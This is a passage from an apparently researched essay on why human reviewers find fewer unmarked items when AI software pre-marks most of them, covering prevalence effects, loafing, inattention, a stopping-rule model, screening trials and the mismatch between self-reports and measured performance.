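Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a breast screening service. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, and missed 12%. They may have missed fewer partly because people take extra care in a test.

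Rarity seems mainly to make people more reluctant to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rarer, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, so the true shift is probably smaller.

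The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right. Reviewers of notes and code rarely get such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate how much rarity affects them. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses of rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

The expected frequency of targets matters as well as the actual frequency. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that people missed fewer rare targets when extra displays containing a target made targets seem more common. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at things that resembled the target, but did not inspect more items overall or become readier to report a target. Reluctance to report a target therefore probably doesn't fully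 explain why people miss rare ones.

Rarity explains the mammography results better than the medical-note results. In Levy and colleagues' study, the program left about 36 phrases per note for people to find, so these phrases were not rare. But they were only about a quarter as common as phrases in a note with nothing marked, and Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts where prevalence dropped further.

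If rarity is the whole cause, people should miss just as many unmarked items when the marked items are deleted from the page as when they are still there.

### Examples crowd out other ideas

Some reviewers have to think of items as well as spot them. For example, a reviewer has to think of an important fact before noticing that a summary leaves it out.

Seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall, an effect known as *part-list cuing*. The psychologist Norman Slamecka (1968) had people learn lists of words. Those who then saw some of the words again as reminders recalled fewer of the others than people who saw none. The reminders may keep coming to mind in place of the other words, or disrupt the order in which people would have recalled them.

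Jansson and Smith (1991) found a related problem, which they called *design fixation*. Engineers who saw an example before they began tended to copy its features, including features the instructions had ruled out.

Something similar happens when the items are in plain sight. Adamo and colleagues describe a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 possible targets. After finding one target, people missed a second less often if it was similar to the first, and least often if it was identical. Finding a gun seems to prepare people to see another gun but to help little with spotting a different kind of threat.

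We would therefore expect people to add items similar to the software's suggestions, and the drop in what they find to be largest for other kinds of items. Spadini and colleagues' results partly fit this, since a comment about an unusual type of bug helped code reviewers find another bug of the same type but not one of a different type.

Part-list cuing should matter less when people can see every candidate and only have to recognise it, so it is a better explanation for critiques or lists of policy topics than for mammograms. In Choi and colleagues' study, policy experts who began with a model's list took most of their final topics from it, as design fixation would predict.

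### Someone else has already checked

*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a task as part of a team than alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a study of human–robot teams, summarises the conditions that make it worse: no one can tell who contributed what, the partner performs well, and the partner's work duplicates the person's own. All three can apply to someone reviewing a page that good software has already marked.

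Cymek and Manzey (2022) showed that double checks by two people have this weakness. Participants checked the quality of chemical products after another person had already done so, and could see that this person made almost no mistakes. Over time they checked less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone. Extra effort would rarely have changed the result, and it would have been difficult to tell from the team's performance how hard they had tried.

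It is less clear that people loaf when their partner is a machine. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a robot. People performed no worse with the robot, but they tended to report less effort. *Idle Minds* (2025) reports that AI's effect on loafing varied with how much people perceived its presence and how confident they were in their own knowledge.

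If loafing causes the loss, changing who reviewers think made the marks should change the size of the loss, even though the page looks the same. The loss should also shrink if each reviewer knows that someone can trace a missed item to them. A loss caused by distraction wouldn't depend on either.

### Looking without taking it in

People can look at something and fail to register what it means. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that some people working with an automated assistant opened all the information they needed to detect an error, but missed it and had no idea what the information had been. Sarter and colleagues (2007) found that most of the pilots they tested looked at the display of the aircraft's active mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

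Looking without seeing is probably more than one process. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) distinguish six forms of it in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*. There is some evidence that engaging more closely with the search helps. Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists who explained their search aloud missed fewer second abnormalities, perhaps because talking made them more deliberate.

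Searching for something rare may itself make people less attentive. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in half of the displays for one group and a tenth for the other. After a quarter of the displays, they asked people whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In statistical models that included mind wandering, rarity usually had little additional effect on misses.

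That may overstate the role of mind wandering. People who searched for rare targets reported more of it than the other group on displays with a T, but there was no clear difference on displays without one, even though nobody could have known in advance which displays had a T. Perhaps finding the T made people feel that they had been concentrating, in which case some of the reports reflect their success rather than their attention during the search.

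When people's minds wandered, they took slightly longer to decide there was no target, so a reviewer who takes plenty of time isn't necessarily paying close attention.

Lapses of attention should also produce fairly random misses, whereas distraction by marks should make different people miss the same items. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, report that misses in searches for a T are largely random. People who missed a target once were generally no more likely than usual to miss it again in the same display. The misses in Levy and colleagues' study were less random, since the loss was largest for compound terms, which the program may have boxed only in part.

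### Someone who checks everything and still misses more

Reviewers may find fewer items in the unmarked parts of the material even when they look at every part and spend as long on the unmarked ones as before. Something close to this happened in the experiment in *Lean back or lean in?*, where people missed more defects when a robot had inspected the circuit boards first, though they searched about as much of each board for about as long.

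Distraction cannot explain this case on its own, because the reviewer looked everywhere. Early stopping cannot explain it either, because the reviewer spent just as long looking. Part-list cuing doesn't explain much if the items are visible. Social loafing could explain why the reviewer would try less hard, but not what they did differently, since coverage and time are unchanged.

Rarity can explain why reviewers find fewer unmarked items without spending less time looking. A reviewer who no longer expects to find unmarked items may notice something suspicious and dismiss it, which takes as long as reporting it. People sometimes give up sooner when targets are rare, but that isn't the only reason they miss more of them. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* reports that people also miss more rare targets in displays they monitor continuously,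 where there is no search to end early. Inattentive processing could also explain the result, because reviewers can look over the page at their usual pace while taking in less of what they see.

False alarms can help to distinguish these two explanations. A more reluctant reviewer reports fewer real items but also fewer false ones. An inattentive reviewer gets worse at telling them apart, so d′ falls. Reluctance has its own measure, the *criterion*:

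c = −½ [z(share of targets caught) + z(share of false alarms)]

Higher values mean that people want more evidence before they report something. The published averages for images without marks from two of the mammography studies give these rough estimates:

| | d′ without software | d′ with software | c without software | c with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues' readers | 1.07 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
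| Kunar and colleagues' volunteers, harder task | 1.96 | 1.44 | 0.14 | −0.26 |

Alberdi and colleagues' readers were much more reluctant to report a cancer on an unmarked image when they had CAD, as the rarity explanation predicts. They were also somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but with only nine unmarked cancers, this could easily be noise. Kunar and colleagues' volunteers became less reluctant, the opposite of what the rarity explanation predicts, but they also got worse at telling the images apart. Inattention or the boredom of searching many more images could explain why they got worse.

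Adamo and colleagues describe a similar division among studies of second abnormalities on chest X-rays. In the older film studies, radiologists caught fewer abnormalities without raising fewer false alarms. In later studies with computed images, detections and false alarms both tended to fall. A single cause seems unlikely to account for all of these results.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

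Coverage and rarity normally change together, because software that marks more items leaves fewer behind. An experimenter could separate them by varying how many items a document contains while keeping its length the same:

| | Half of the items marked | 80% of the items marked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unmarked items | 40 items, 20 marked | 100 items, 80 marked |
| 5 unmarked items | 10 items, 5 marked | 25 items, 20 marked |

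The same five unmarked items would appear in every version, so differences in difficulty couldn't affect the comparison. Each version would need two control copies, one with all the items but no marks and one with the marked items deleted. A different group of people would read each copy, since anyone who had seen the five items before might remember them.

The experimenter would also tell some reviewers that an AI had made the marks, others that a colleague had, and a third group that the researchers had marked a random selection of the items. This last explanation would give reviewers no reason to think that the rest of the page is clear.

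If rarity is the only cause, people should find fewer of the five items in the bottom row than in the top row, and coverage should make no difference within a row. They should also find no more of the items when the marked ones are deleted. If recall falls as coverage rises within a row, the marks must be causing part of the drop. Eye tracking could then show whether people looked at less of the unmarked text or looked at all of it for less time.

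A difference between the AI and colleague groups would suggest that people's beliefs about who shares the work affect how much they find. If the loss disappeared in the random-selection group, it must occur mainly because people take the marks as a sign that someone has already searched the page. If the loss remained, distraction would be a better explanation.

Inattention needs a separate test, because someone can look at a passage for the usual time without taking it in. The experimenter could occasionally cover the page and ask the reader what the last unmarked passage said. If people whose pages had marks looked at that passage for as long as people whose pages had none, but remembered less of it, inattention would be the most likely explanation.

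Such an experiment would have to be large. Hollingworth and colleagues calculated that 40 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.46 standard deviations if each person served as their own control. Detecting a difference half that size would take roughly four times as many people, and comparing separate groups would take even more. An experiment of that size is feasible with volunteers and forest scenes, but would be very hard with radiologists.

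## Mistake or sensible saving of effort

Someone who searches less once software has marked most of the items may be acting sensibly. Searching takes time and attention, and an extra minute achieves less when fewer items remain. On this view, the saved effort often justifies lower unsuggested recall. A simple model shows how far this argument holds and which of its assumptions the experiments support.

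### When to stop searching

Suppose a document contains n items, all equally easy to find, and a person who searches for time t finds n(1 − e^(−kt)) of them. The constant k measures how quickly they search. The person finds items quickly at first, then more slowly as fewer remain. After time t, there are n·e^(−kt) items left to find, and the person is finding them at a rate of n·k·e^(−kt).

Let v be the value of an item and w the cost of a unit of time. Searching is worthwhile as long as it yields more value than it costs, so the person should stop when

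v·n·k·e^(−kt) = w

Dividing both sides by vk gives the number of items still missing at that point:

n·e^(−kt) = w/(vk)

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so a sensible person leaves the same number of items behind however many there were at the start, as long as there were more than that number.

Suppose a person stops searching when 7 items are still missing. Working alone on a document with 100 items, they find 93. If software correctly suggests 75 of the items and checking the suggestions takes no time, they find 18 of the remaining 25. Their recall on the unsuggested items is then 72%, and their search time falls from ln(100/7)/k to ln(25/7)/k, a saving of 52%. Anyone who looked only at the unsuggested items would report a 21-point loss in recall, although total recall is still 93%.

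A fall in unsuggested recall therefore doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. The clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study searched more than they would have under this model's stopping rule, since their total recall rose slightly. Judging by the published medians, people without boxes missed about 66 of the 449 phrases. Someone following the stopping rule would have left about 66 of the 108 unsuggested phrases unlabelled and found 39% of them, but people with boxes found 58%. They may have read each note to the end, however much was already marked.

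### Whether people save anything

In practice, checking suggestions takes time. If the person in the example needs an hour to find 93 items alone, the suggestions save about 31 minutes of searching, but checking 75 suggestions at 25 seconds each would use up all of that time. The code reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments took longer on average than those who started from nothing. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study in which AI raised readers' sensitivity from 83% to 86% while reading time hardly changed (146 and 149 seconds). That improvement is worthwhile, but it is different from the time saving in the model.

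Finding less is harder to defend when it saves no time. In South and colleagues' study, annotators given poor suggestions found slightly fewer identifying details and were no faster. The people who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked missed more defects, although they searched for about as long. Perhaps they saved mental effort instead. But if we count savings in effort that nobody measured, we could call any loss sensible.

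The stopping rule also requires people to know roughly how many items are left. Suppose the reviewer in the example sees the 75 suggestions and believes the software catches 90% of items, when it really catches 75%. They will expect about 83 items, 8 of them unmarked. Since they are willing to leave 7, they will stop almost at once, having found 4 of the 25 unmarked items. Their total is 79, 14 fewer than they would have found alone. An alert reviewer would notice that unmarked items were turning up three times as fast as expected and would keep looking. But few of the readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study seem to have noticed how much worse their software had become.

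Even a well-informed reviewer may weigh effort and missed items differently from the people who depend on the work. If a missed item is five times as bad for a patient as for the reviewer, the patient would want the search to continue until 1.4 items were missing on average, rather than 7. Stopping at 7 could then be sensible for the reviewer but a mistake for the hospital.

### Effort when the AI is better

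Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, made a similar argument about hiring. In the model, a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good, and an AI's advice implies a probability p that the candidate is. A correct decision is worth 1. If the recruiter follows the advice, they will be right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. They can also investigate the candidate, which always gives the right answer but costs C, which is less than ½. They should therefore investigate only when p lies between C and 1 − C.

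Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI's advice makes a candidate 92% likely to be good, following it is worth 0.92 and investigating is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.90, so the recruiter follows the advice and misjudges 8% of such candidates. If a less precise AI had put the probability at 85%, the recruiter would have investigated and been right.

As the AI becomes more precise, fewer candidates are worth investigating. The recruiter's accuracy is therefore perfect with a useless AI, because they investigate everyone, and with a perfect AI, but lower in between. In this model, a better AI never leaves the recruiter worse off once we count the effort saved. But it can harm the employer, who wants correct decisions and doesn't do the investigating.

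To test the idea, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each and pick out applicants with enough mathematical ability for a software job. The CVs described people who had taken a maths test in an international survey, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked with no AI or with one of three AIs, assigned at random, and knew roughly how accurate theirs was. The first 12 CVs were for practice. These are the adjusted results for the other 32:

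| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per CV | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 11 seconds less on each CV than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as those with no AI (the small difference was not statistically significant). The weaker AI seems to have made recruiters work harder, perhaps because they had to weigh up doubtful advice. There is little sign that the better AI made them work less than they would have alone.

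Dell'Acqua also concluded that recruiters were less accurate with the better AI, but that result is fragile. The two groups' shares of correct decisions did not differ significantly, and their scores on a ten-point scale that also counted confidence showed only a borderline difference (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

In the model, effort always produces the right answer, but real recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate could have roughly matched it by always following its advice, but they were right only 74% of the time. They lost accuracy by overruling good advice, which we would not expect from people who were not paying attention.

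In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found clearer evidence that people save effort, mostly where it makes sense to do so. The researchers paid participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and in some conditions they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. With the estimates, average time per statement fell from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, and the share of statements for which participants used outside sources fell from 69% to 63%. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. In an earlier round, people spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certain to be true than on those it gave a 50% chance.

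Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that, because people made less effort, the chance that their own information pointed to the right answer fell by only 0.1 percentage points overall. It fell by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true. People cut back most where the AI left the least doubt, which is roughly what sensible people would do.

Participants were worse at using the AI's estimates. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to follow it, but they trusted their own findings too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Such overconfidence would also interfere with the stopping rule, because people who overrate their own search will decide too soon that they have finished.

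The researchers got better results by dividing the work. When the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged only the rest, accuracy rose to 74.9%, and people's time, averaged over all statements, fell to 20 seconds. This works because the AI has a confidence estimate for every statement. If software misses an item, there is no estimate for it, so nobody can set it aside for a person to check.

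### When correcting takes extra work

Adding an item usually takes more work than accepting one. In Levy and colleagues' study, people could accept a box with one click, but to add a phrase they had to highlight it and choose a label. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how much a small extra step matters. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, although the researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type the right value for any figure they marked as incorrect.

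People who had to type marked fewer figures as incorrect, as the economic argument implies. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy in this task did not suffer. It was 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to type.

The same reluctance could lower unsuggested recall even when people search the whole page. A reviewer who is fairly sure that an unmarked phrase needs a label may still leave it alone if adding the label takes ten seconds. This would look like a failure to search, but a quicker way to add labels would fix it.

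Other results from the experiment fit less well with the idea that people were checking sensibly. Everyone saw the same ten tables and, from the fourth table on, the same suggested figures. Yet people who had been more favourable to AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate. They seem to have relied on their general opinion of AI rather than on the quality of the figures.

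The first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people treated the remaining seven, although three errors in a row should make a sensible person more careful. Perhaps many participants didn't notice the errors. A bonus for accuracy had no clear effect either, although the stopping rule implies that people should search harder when each item is worth more to them. The bonus was a weak test of this, since it was only £0.75 and went to the most accurate tenth.

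### More cancers found with less reading

The strongest case for accepting that people search somewhat less for themselves comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with AI-supported screening. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. It also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

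Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 vs. 1.76 per 1,000 women), though that difference could be due to chance. Sánchez reports that the AI also cut the reading workload by 44%.

Radiologists found more cancers with much less reading and no more false alarms. If they missed some unmarked cancers they would have caught without AI, the other gains more than made up for it. Anyone who wants to withhold AI support because it makes people search less has to explain why that concern outweighs a benefit of this size.

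However, the trial tested a whole workflow. The 80.5% combines cancers that the AI marked with any that it missed, and the AI changed both the number of radiologists who read each mammogram and what they saw. We therefore can't tell from the result whether radiologists caught fewer of the unmarked cancers, or whether another way of presenting the marks would have worked even better.

The rise in sensitivity also comes mainly from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from having fewer appear later. Sánchez gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Dividing these by all the cancers that came to light reproduces the trial's percentages almost exactly:

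With AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74.0%

Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The German screening study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, comes closer to counting unmarked cancers separately. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, but radiologists saw the tags only if they chose to use the AI viewer. When at least one radiologist used the viewer, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. When neither radiologist used it, they found 25 in 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000.

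Reduced searching would produce this pattern. But the counts are tiny, and radiologists may have preferred the AI viewer for easier examinations. Even if the whole difference is real, it is one missed cancer in about 10,000 tagged examinations. With AI, radiologists found about one more cancer per 1,000 women overall, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, rather than 17.6% higher. On those figures, radiologists gained very little by searching these examinations, so spending less time on them was reasonable.

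### When unsuggested items matter more

In the stopping model, the person misses seven items with or without suggestions. When the person works alone, the missed items are spread across the document, and only about two are of the kind that the software misses, compared with all seven when the person has suggestions.

This worsens the training loop that worried Levy and colleagues. If developers trained the next model on these labels, 28% of the items the previous model missed would have no label, rather than 7%. Reviewers who then started from the new model's suggestions would probably face many of the same gaps and overlook some of them again.

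Beck and colleagues raise the same concern and cite Fort and Sagot (2010), who found that errors in pre-annotated text were more systematic than the errors people make alone. A model can learn systematic errors, whereas random ones partly cancel out over many training examples. The argument is convincing, but Beck and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

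Suggestions can also make a second reviewer less useful. Suppose that two people review the same document and that one person's misses are unrelated to the other's. Working alone, each misses 7% of the items, so the number that both miss is on average

100 × 0.07² ≈ 0.5

If both start from the same 75 suggestions, each misses 28% of the other 25 items, and the number that both miss is

25 × 0.28² ≈ 2

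Each reviewer still ends with 93 items, but the pair misses four times as many as before. In general, if c is the software's coverage, two such reviewers miss 1/(1 − c) times as many items with shared suggestions as without them. With three reviewers, this factor is squared, giving 16 in this example. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same difficult items, so they would miss more either way. An organisation that pays for a second opinion would not notice the change by checking each reviewer's total.

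One way to avoid this is to keep the reviewers independent of the software. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the AI acted as a third reader and two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing its results, so its mistakes could not influence where they looked. But both radiologists still had to read every mammogram, which gives up the saving in work that made the Swedish trial attractive.

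A sensible reviewer also searches longer when a few faults are severe. Suppose that 5 of the 25 unsuggested items are ten times as valuable as an ordinary item, and that the reviewer cannot tell in advance which they are. The 25 items are worth as much as 70 ordinary ones. A sensible reviewer searches until the missing items are together worth about 7 ordinary ones, which means finding 90% of the 25. Someone who stopped at 72% because the page looked nearly complete would miss an average of 1.4 severe faults rather than 0.5.

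The German study offers weak evidence of this problem. Although radiologists found more cancers overall with AI, they found about 29% fewer invasive cancers of grade 3, the most abnormal grade (95% confidence interval: 1% to 48% fewer). The researchers compared many subgroups, so one result like this could easily be due to chance, but it concerns the cancers that are most important for a screening programme to find.

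### As coverage rises

The stopping model has an odd implication for better software. The table uses the same document of 100 items and a person who is willing to leave 7 behind:

| Coverage | Unsuggested items | Found by the person | Unsuggested recall | Total recall | Search time compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 93 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| 50% | 50 | 43 | 86% | 93% | 74% |
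| 75% | 25 | 18 | 72% | 93% | 48% |
| 90% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 93% | 13% |
| 95% | 5 | 0 | 0% | 95% | 0% |

Until coverage reaches 93%, improving the software saves time but doesn't make the result more complete. Beyond that point, the person has no reason to search, and total recall equals the software's coverage.

This supports the case for saving effort, because when the AI's suggestions cover 95% of the items, a person who ignores the unmarked text misses five, fewer than they would have missed alone. If the remaining items are also harder to find, it makes sense to search even less. Halving k doubles the number of items that a sensible person leaves unfound, from 7 to 14.

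But the person also no longer catches what the software misses, and the amount it misses can change. A program that finds 95% of the items in one hospital's notes might find only 60% in another's. Reviewers who had learned not to search would then hand in 60 of every 100 items, where they would once have found 93, and they might assume there were fewer marks because the notes were simpler.

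## Why people report more initiative than they show

People who choose to put in less effort know they are doing so, and the clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study don't seem to have known. Everyone who worked with boxes thought the boxes made the remaining phrases easier to label, yet only one of them found a larger share of those phrases than before. They had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. They may have been mistaken, since people rarely notice what they miss. Or their answers and the researchers' measurements may have been about different things, in which case both could be right.

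### What the answers are about

Self-reported agency covers several feelings and judgements, and each needs a different check.

| What people report | Behaviour that could support or contradict it | Behaviour that settles little |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Search time, area covered, number of fixations | Number of items found |
| Thoroughness | Share of the unmarked material examined, unsuggested recall | Total recall |
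| Responsibility | Whether they keep checking when the software seems reliable | A single missed item |
| Ease | Time and mental effort per item | Unsuggested recall |
| Control | Whether they reject or change suggestions they disagree with | Number of correct suggestions accepted |
| Performance | Total recall for the joint result, unsuggested recall for the person's own part | Search time |

Of thoroughness, effort, control, and responsibility, thoroughness is the closest to initiative. Effort and control are poor substitutes because people can work hard and stay in control while reviewing only the suggestions. Responsibility is the hardest to check because people can feel fully responsible for work they did badly.

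Someone who says they performed well may mean that the finished page is good, which can be true even if they contributed less to it than they would have alone.

### The circuit-board experiment

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch compared ratings with behaviour in *Lean back or lean in?*, their 2023 experiment on checking a robot's work. They recruited 44 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in images of circuit boards, and analysed the results of 42. One group worked alone. The other believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked the defects. The arm only imitated an inspection, and the researchers had prepared the marks.

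Everyone saw the same 320 images, in four blocks of 80 with 24 defects each. The images were blurred except inside a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board they uncovered and for how long. The robot appeared to mark all 72 defects in the first three blocks. In the last block, it marked 19 and missed five. The researchers had told students in the robot group to look for missed defects and remove wrong marks, but they gave no one feedback during the 90 minutes of work.

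Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects (85%), while students checking after the robot found 3.3 (66%; p = 0.029). The gap is similar in size to the one among Levy and colleagues' clinicians. If the groups had 22 and 20 students, as the averages imply, the students working alone missed 17 of their 110 chances to find a defect, and those with the robot missed 34 of their 100.

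The other measures did not show this. Both groups uncovered around 90% of the images on average, with no significant difference in area (p = 0.395) or search time (p = 0.708). Their self-ratings on four statements did not differ significantly either (all p > 0.14). Both groups strongly agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search. They thought they had done a very good job and felt responsible for the task, and they were neutral about whether their effort had slackened.

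The students with the robot rated themselves just as high as the others did, so anyone relying on the questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the robot made no difference to how well people searched.

The evidence for the loss is weak because it rests on five defects and 42 people. The p value also looks one-sided, meaning that the researchers tested only for a loss, not a gain. A two-sided test on the published Z score would give about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers predicted a loss, so a one-sided test is defensible, but it makes the result look stronger than it is. They also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one of them about working with robots, so different kinds of student may have signed up for each.

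The evidence that both groups searched equally is also limited. The tests of area and time left out the last block, the only one in which the robot missed anything. The published averages suggest that the groups stayed similar in that block, but finding no difference among 42 people doesn't show that there was none. People can also uncover an area with a mouse without examining it. Cymek and colleagues thought the students had kept up the physical routine while paying less attention, and suggested that future studies measure mental effort through brain activity.

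The students were arguably right to rate their performance highly. If those with the robot kept all 91 of its marks, their final results included about 94 of the 96 defects, or 98%, while the students working alone found about 80%. None of the four statements was about the defects that the robot had missed. The ratings covered the whole session, and the robot had missed 5 of the 96 defects.

### Why the loss is hard to notice

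People can't remember missing items they never noticed. The hypothetical reviewer from earlier adds 14 of the 25 items that the software failed to suggest. That person will remember finding those 14, and perhaps correcting some bad suggestions, but not missing the other 11, so most of what they can recall about the session is success.

Comparing the session with earlier work wouldn't help much. The same reviewer working alone found 84 items, including 18 of the 25 that the software would have missed. But the reviewer couldn't tell from the unmarked page which 18 those were, and so couldn't compare 14 with 18 even with a perfect memory of both sessions.

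A page with many marks also looks complete. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how well people notice gaps in a list that seems complete. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs listed reasons a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, and ended with a branch for all other problems.

People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems" and another 39% to the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. A second group saw a tree without those three branches. If they had noticed what was missing, they should have put about 47% of failures under "all other problems", but they put 14% there. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

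These people were estimating probabilities rather than searching, and some may have counted the missing causes under the remaining branches. But a reviewer looking at 75 marks has to make much the same judgement about how much the marks leave out. If reviewers underestimate it as badly, they will think they have finished when they haven't, and will sincerely describe their search as thorough.

People could correct the mistake if they remembered which parts of the page they had only skimmed, but they remember poorly where they looked. In *You think you know where you looked?*, Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe (2016) had people view scenes for three seconds and then click where they thought they had looked. With natural scenes, people were no better at identifying where they had looked than at guessing where someone else would look.

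Showing people where they are looking barely helps them remember it afterwards. Kok, Aizenman and colleagues (2017), in *Even if I showed you where you looked*, asked 17 people to search crowded "Where's Waldo" pictures. In some trials, the picture was dimmed except for a bright spot that followed their gaze. The researchers then drew circles around the places where people had looked and the places they reported looking, and measured the overlap. It was 26% without the bright spot and 28% with it. Chance would give 21%, and the best achievable score was 66%, so without the spot people got only about a ninth of the way from chance to the best score.

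The evidence is mixed on whether people know where they looked. In three experiments reported in *Where have eye been?* (Foulsham and Kingstone, 2013), people could tell their own fixations from an alternative more often than chance. But someone who remembers seeing a dog in a picture can infer that they looked at it without remembering the eye movement. In *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements* (2017), participants trying to identify their own saccade, a single jump of the eyes, did no better than chance.

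These experiments concern fine detail over a few seconds. A clinician who went back through the second half of a note probably remembers doing so, but is unlikely to know which lines they skipped. Even accurately remembering where they looked wouldn't tell them what they overlooked, because people often look straight at the items they miss.

People can also mistake an easy review for a thorough one. A second pass through a page may turn up little because little is left to find or because the reader is taking little in. Either way, the review feels easy and the page seems nearly finished. Someone who expects the software to be good will naturally prefer the first explanation. Their confidence is not much help in telling the two apart, since Tufano and colleagues' code reviewers were about equally confident with and without AI comments.

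### When the report is true

A clinician's report that suggestions made the work easier can be accurate even if their unsuggested recall was lower. Unsuggested recall doesn't measure how hard the clinicians worked, how tired they were or how pleasant they found the task.

In the four comments that Levy and colleagues published, no user claims to have found more phrases. Even User A reported only double-checking the unlabelled parts, which could be checked with screen recordings but not with recall.

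The survey answer that everyone gave was about labelling the remaining phrases, not noticing them. A product team with encouraging survey results might easily mistake it for evidence that people noticed more phrases.

Researchers can show that a report is false only if they measured what it claims. Most of the clinicians would have been wrong to say, "I found more of the unmarked phrases than I would have found without the boxes." "I read the unmarked text as closely as before" might also have been false, but recall can fall for other reasons, so researchers would need to know how closely people read to be sure.

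If people's answers are true but describe how easy the work was, a hospital can't use them to decide whether its annotators need a second check, because that depends on how much the annotators miss.

Researchers could measure this by asking people how many real items they think are still missing from the finished page. People can answer with or without suggestions, and researchers can count how many are actually missing. The invented reviewer misses 16 items when working alone and 12 with suggestions. Suppose they guess 8 when working alone and 2 with suggestions. Their guess has fallen from half the true number to a sixth of it, so their confidence in the page has grown much more than the page has improved. A guess of 6 with suggestions would still be half the true number, so their judgement would be no worse than before.

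### Judging AI's effect on one's own work

Researchers have compared people's estimates with measurements for time, though not for recall. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they needed to do, forecast how long each would take with and without AI, and then worked on 246 of them. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Afterwards, the developers estimated how much AI had sped them up, and METR checked their estimates against their working times.

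Before starting, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the saving had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate than the developers', predicting savings of 38% to 39%.

The developers' impression did not match the working times they had recorded themselves. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. Someone who spends 119 minutes on a task and thinks AI saved 20% of the time is assuming that it would have taken about 149 minutes unaided. By the trial's estimate, it would have taken 100.

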